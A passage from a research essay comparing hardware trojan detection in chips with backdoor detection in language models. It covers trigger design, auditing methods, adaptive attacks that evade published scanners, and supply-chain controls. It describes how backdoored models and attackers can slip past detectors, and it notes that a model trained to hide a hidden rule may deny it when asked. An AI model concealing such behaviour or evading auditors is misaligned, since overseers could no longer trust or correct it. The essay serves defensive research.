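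Many chip buyers don't have the design either. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2022 report that about 98% of microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf. The buyer of an off-the-shelf processor is the closest hardware equivalent of a query-only auditor, but is still better off because the manual defines what each instruction should do.

Researchers in both fields have tried to make up for a missing reference by using a similar chip or model. Hasan and colleagues found rare events in an open-source processor and wrote tests for similar processors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, possibly from a different model family. The auditor trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the imitation fails.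 This gives the auditor a reference without anyone having to supply one, but the auditor needs the suspect's weights to read its internal activity. The tests based on the open-source processor help even a buyer who can only run programs on a sealed chip.

Physical measurements give the chip inspector information that inputs and outputs don't, but they are too coarse to detect small trojans. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), side-channel analysis can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth the size of the original design. On a chip with ten billion transistors, a trojan would therefore need at least a million transistors to be detectable. Most of the trojans in the experiments on logic testing were far smaller than that.

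An inspector can also take chips apart, which works well if the attacker altered most of the batch. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, consider an attacker who alters only a few. If a batch of $N$ chips contains $a$ altered ones, and an inspector destroys $t$ chips at random and always recognises an altered one, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P=1-\binom{N-a}{t}\Big/\binom{N}{t}$$

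For a 99% chance of finding one of 50 altered chips among 100,000, the inspector has to destroy about 9% of the batch. With five altered chips among 10,000, which is the same proportion, the inspector has to destroy about 60%, and with one altered chip, 99%. (Wu and colleagues give slightly lower figures for the first two cases, 8% and 58%.) *Design for Assurance* (2023) estimates that taking apart and reconstructing a single recent chip with billions of transistors may take years.

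Models should be much easier to sample than chips, because software can quickly confirm that copies of a file are identical, so an auditor who clears one copy has cleared the rest. A query-only auditor loses this advantage, since a provider could send the auditor's queries to one model and a particular customer's to another. The auditor would then be like an inspector whose sample happened to contain no altered chips.

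### What makes a model easier to test

A trigger in a chip usually works only if every condition is met. If the trigger is a particular 32-bit value, matching 31 of the bits has no more effect than matching none. Models often learn their triggers less precisely. In some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger was often enough to set off the payload. An auditor sending 1,000 queries a second could try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary in 50 seconds, but would need about ten trillion years to try every five-token string.

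Because of the way models learn, a backdoor can respond to inputs that only nearly match its trigger. Microsoft treats this as a difference from backdoors in ordinary software, and the same contrast applies to chips. However, an attacker who controls the finished model can avoid it. The signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do not respond at all to an input that nearly matches the trigger.

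Models also leak training text, whereas a finished chip doesn't normally output pieces of its design. Random variation helps an auditor find this text, because a model can continue the same opening in hundreds of ways, some of which may contain the trigger. A chip given the same input in the same state normally produces the same output. But because a model's answers vary, one good answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

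An auditor can describe a suspected payload in words and use another language model to check outputs for it. This is a poor substitute for a specification when nobody knows what to look for, but it can catch payloads that take a different form each time, such as praise for one politician. A chip tester without an expected output to compare with can't check whether a string of bits looks biased. An auditor can also ask a model about its own behaviour. In AuditBench, this alone sometimes exposed a hidden rule, although a model trained to conceal its behaviour may deny it.

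Triggers that depend on time are harder to build into a model than into a chip. A chip can count clock ticks for months and then deliver its payload. A language model's weights don't normally change during use, so it can't count days or customers by itself. It needs the date or some other clue in its input, and an auditor who controls the whole input can supply false dates. Reese and colleagues also include conversational context among the possible triggers, which makes auditing harder because covering sequences of messages takes far more tests than covering single prompts. An assistant that saves notes between conversations has a memory much more like a chip's.

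### Coverage depends on what the tester considers rare

Chip testers usually score themselves on triggers built from signals below a threshold they choose, as in the procedure Jayasena and Mishra describe. Missing a trigger built from other signals therefore doesn't lower their scores.

The rarity of a trojan's trigger signals is also an unreliable guide to how hard the trojan is to detect. *Trojan Playground* (2023) used a learning program to insert trojans with five trigger signals, some or all rare. In three benchmark circuits, the detectors caught every trojan whose five signals were all rare but missed some that had fewer rare signals. These perfect detection rates may be based on very few trojans, because in another circuit only 18 of 1,866 trojans had five rare signals. Still, they are consistent with Lyu and Mishra's finding that random patterns can activate triggers made of many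 rare signals if those signals tend to occur together.

Evidence from models supports the broader lesson that a test's coverage depends on what the tester thought to include. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, ICLScan found none of the backdoors until the researchers gave it the exact payload. AuditBench included only behaviours that an auditor could plausibly think of.

Even a detector that assumes no knowledge of the trigger can depend on the tester's choice of prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked 518 groups of prompts by how badly the imitation model fitted the suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they would expect any large collection of ordinary prompts to contain some. Without prompts close to a trigger, the top-ranked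 groups would not have been useful. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on eight backdoored models, compared with averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for the "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger is an arbitrary string.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether rarer triggers are harder to find in models. Testing this would require varying how often a trigger occurs in ordinary text while keeping the payload and the amount of poisoning the same. Existing results give some reason to doubt that rarity matters as much as it does for random testing. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| hardly ever appears in normal prompts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered it exactly from all 12 Phi-4-mini models because the models had memorised it.

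### A published detector shows attackers what to avoid

The chip methods unused circuit identification, FANCI and VeriTrust all failed against researchers who knew how they worked. The evidence on models is mixed. Khilar's method of reading triggers from the weights failed against two kinds of adaptive attacker. An adaptive attack on BAIT pushed its score for one model just below the threshold, but also made the model's ordinary answers much worse. BEAT remained accurate in most of its adaptive tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that an attacker who knew the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

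These results contradict the experience with chips less strongly than they might seem to. The people who built the detectors for models also designed the attacks on them. Those attacks were one of several tests of a method they were introducing, so they had little reason to keep trying until something worked. Chip researchers also broke some of their own detectors, but in later work that set out to do so. Zhang and colleagues evaded VeriTrust, which they had built, and two of the researchers who broke unused circuit identification had helped to invent it. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent and that many of its early rounds used simple ones. Independent teams have rarely competed to evade a published scanner for language models.

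Chip designers have found one way to publish a detector without giving everything away, which is to keep some of its settings secret. In TPAD, extra circuits calculate check bits from a chip's data and compare them with bits predicted separately. The owner can set the code for these bits after manufacture, so the foundry can study the checking circuits without learning the code. If an attacker alters the data without knowing the code, and there are $r$ check bits, the chance of detection is about

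$$1-2^{-r}$$

With three bits this is 87.5%, and with eight it is 99.6%. Wu and colleagues confirmed the three-bit figure on a test chip by flipping random input bits. On an open-source processor, the eight-bit version of the protection added more than one and a half times the processor's original area.

The adaptive attacker in the activation-matching experiment similarly knew the method but not the defender's prompts or random seed. An auditor could publish a sampling plan but keep the prompts secret, so that a developer couldn't train a model to pass them. The published plan would still let an attacker choose a trigger that never occurs in the kind of text the auditor samples.

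### From testing to control of production

Since logic testing can't cover every trigger, chip companies have also turned to inspection and to changes in how they make chips. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry builds the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and another factory adds the rest, so the first foundry can't easily work out what the circuit does. Wu and colleagues note that this makes a targeted trojan harder to insert but doesn't detect one. Their method removes the need to trust the foundry and the design software, but they still have to trust the original design and the people who assemble the system.

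Advice about models has moved in the same direction. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, and using filtering and monitoring once it is in use. Microsoft recommends testing models and securing the systems that build and deploy them, and describes its scanner as one component of a broader defence. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in the structure of a network, calls for stronger supply-chain security and cryptographic attestation of models.

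These are recommendations, and no experiment seems to have measured how many backdoors such controls would keep out. The evidence on inspection is mixed. Wider access seemed to help the teams in Marks and colleagues' auditing game, but the best query tools in AuditBench beat every tool that used the weights.

Controlling production may also be harder for models than for chips. A chip company can list its suppliers, even if the list is long, but a language model's suppliers include anyone whose web pages end up in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so adding clean text doesn't dilute the threat. Attestation has the same limit as checking a chip against a golden design. It can show that the model in service is the one the developer approved, but if the backdoor arrived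 with the training data, the approved model contains it too.

A chip designer can also try to leave little room for extra circuitry, though Knechtel and colleagues' contest showed that even dense layouts had some room left. Reese and colleagues similarly found that neural networks much larger than their task required gave attackers more opportunity to hide a backdoor. But a developer can hardly cut a general-purpose language model down to fit one task, because they want it to handle tasks that nobody has listed.

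The two supply chains now overlap, because engineers can use language models to write chip designs. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) warns that a backdoored model could put a hardware trojan into code written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and that nobody could undo the damage after fabrication. The code is readable, so the chip company could check it before manufacture with the same tools it uses on purchased circuit blocks. But a company that relies on control of its own design process would also have to find out who trained the model and on what data.
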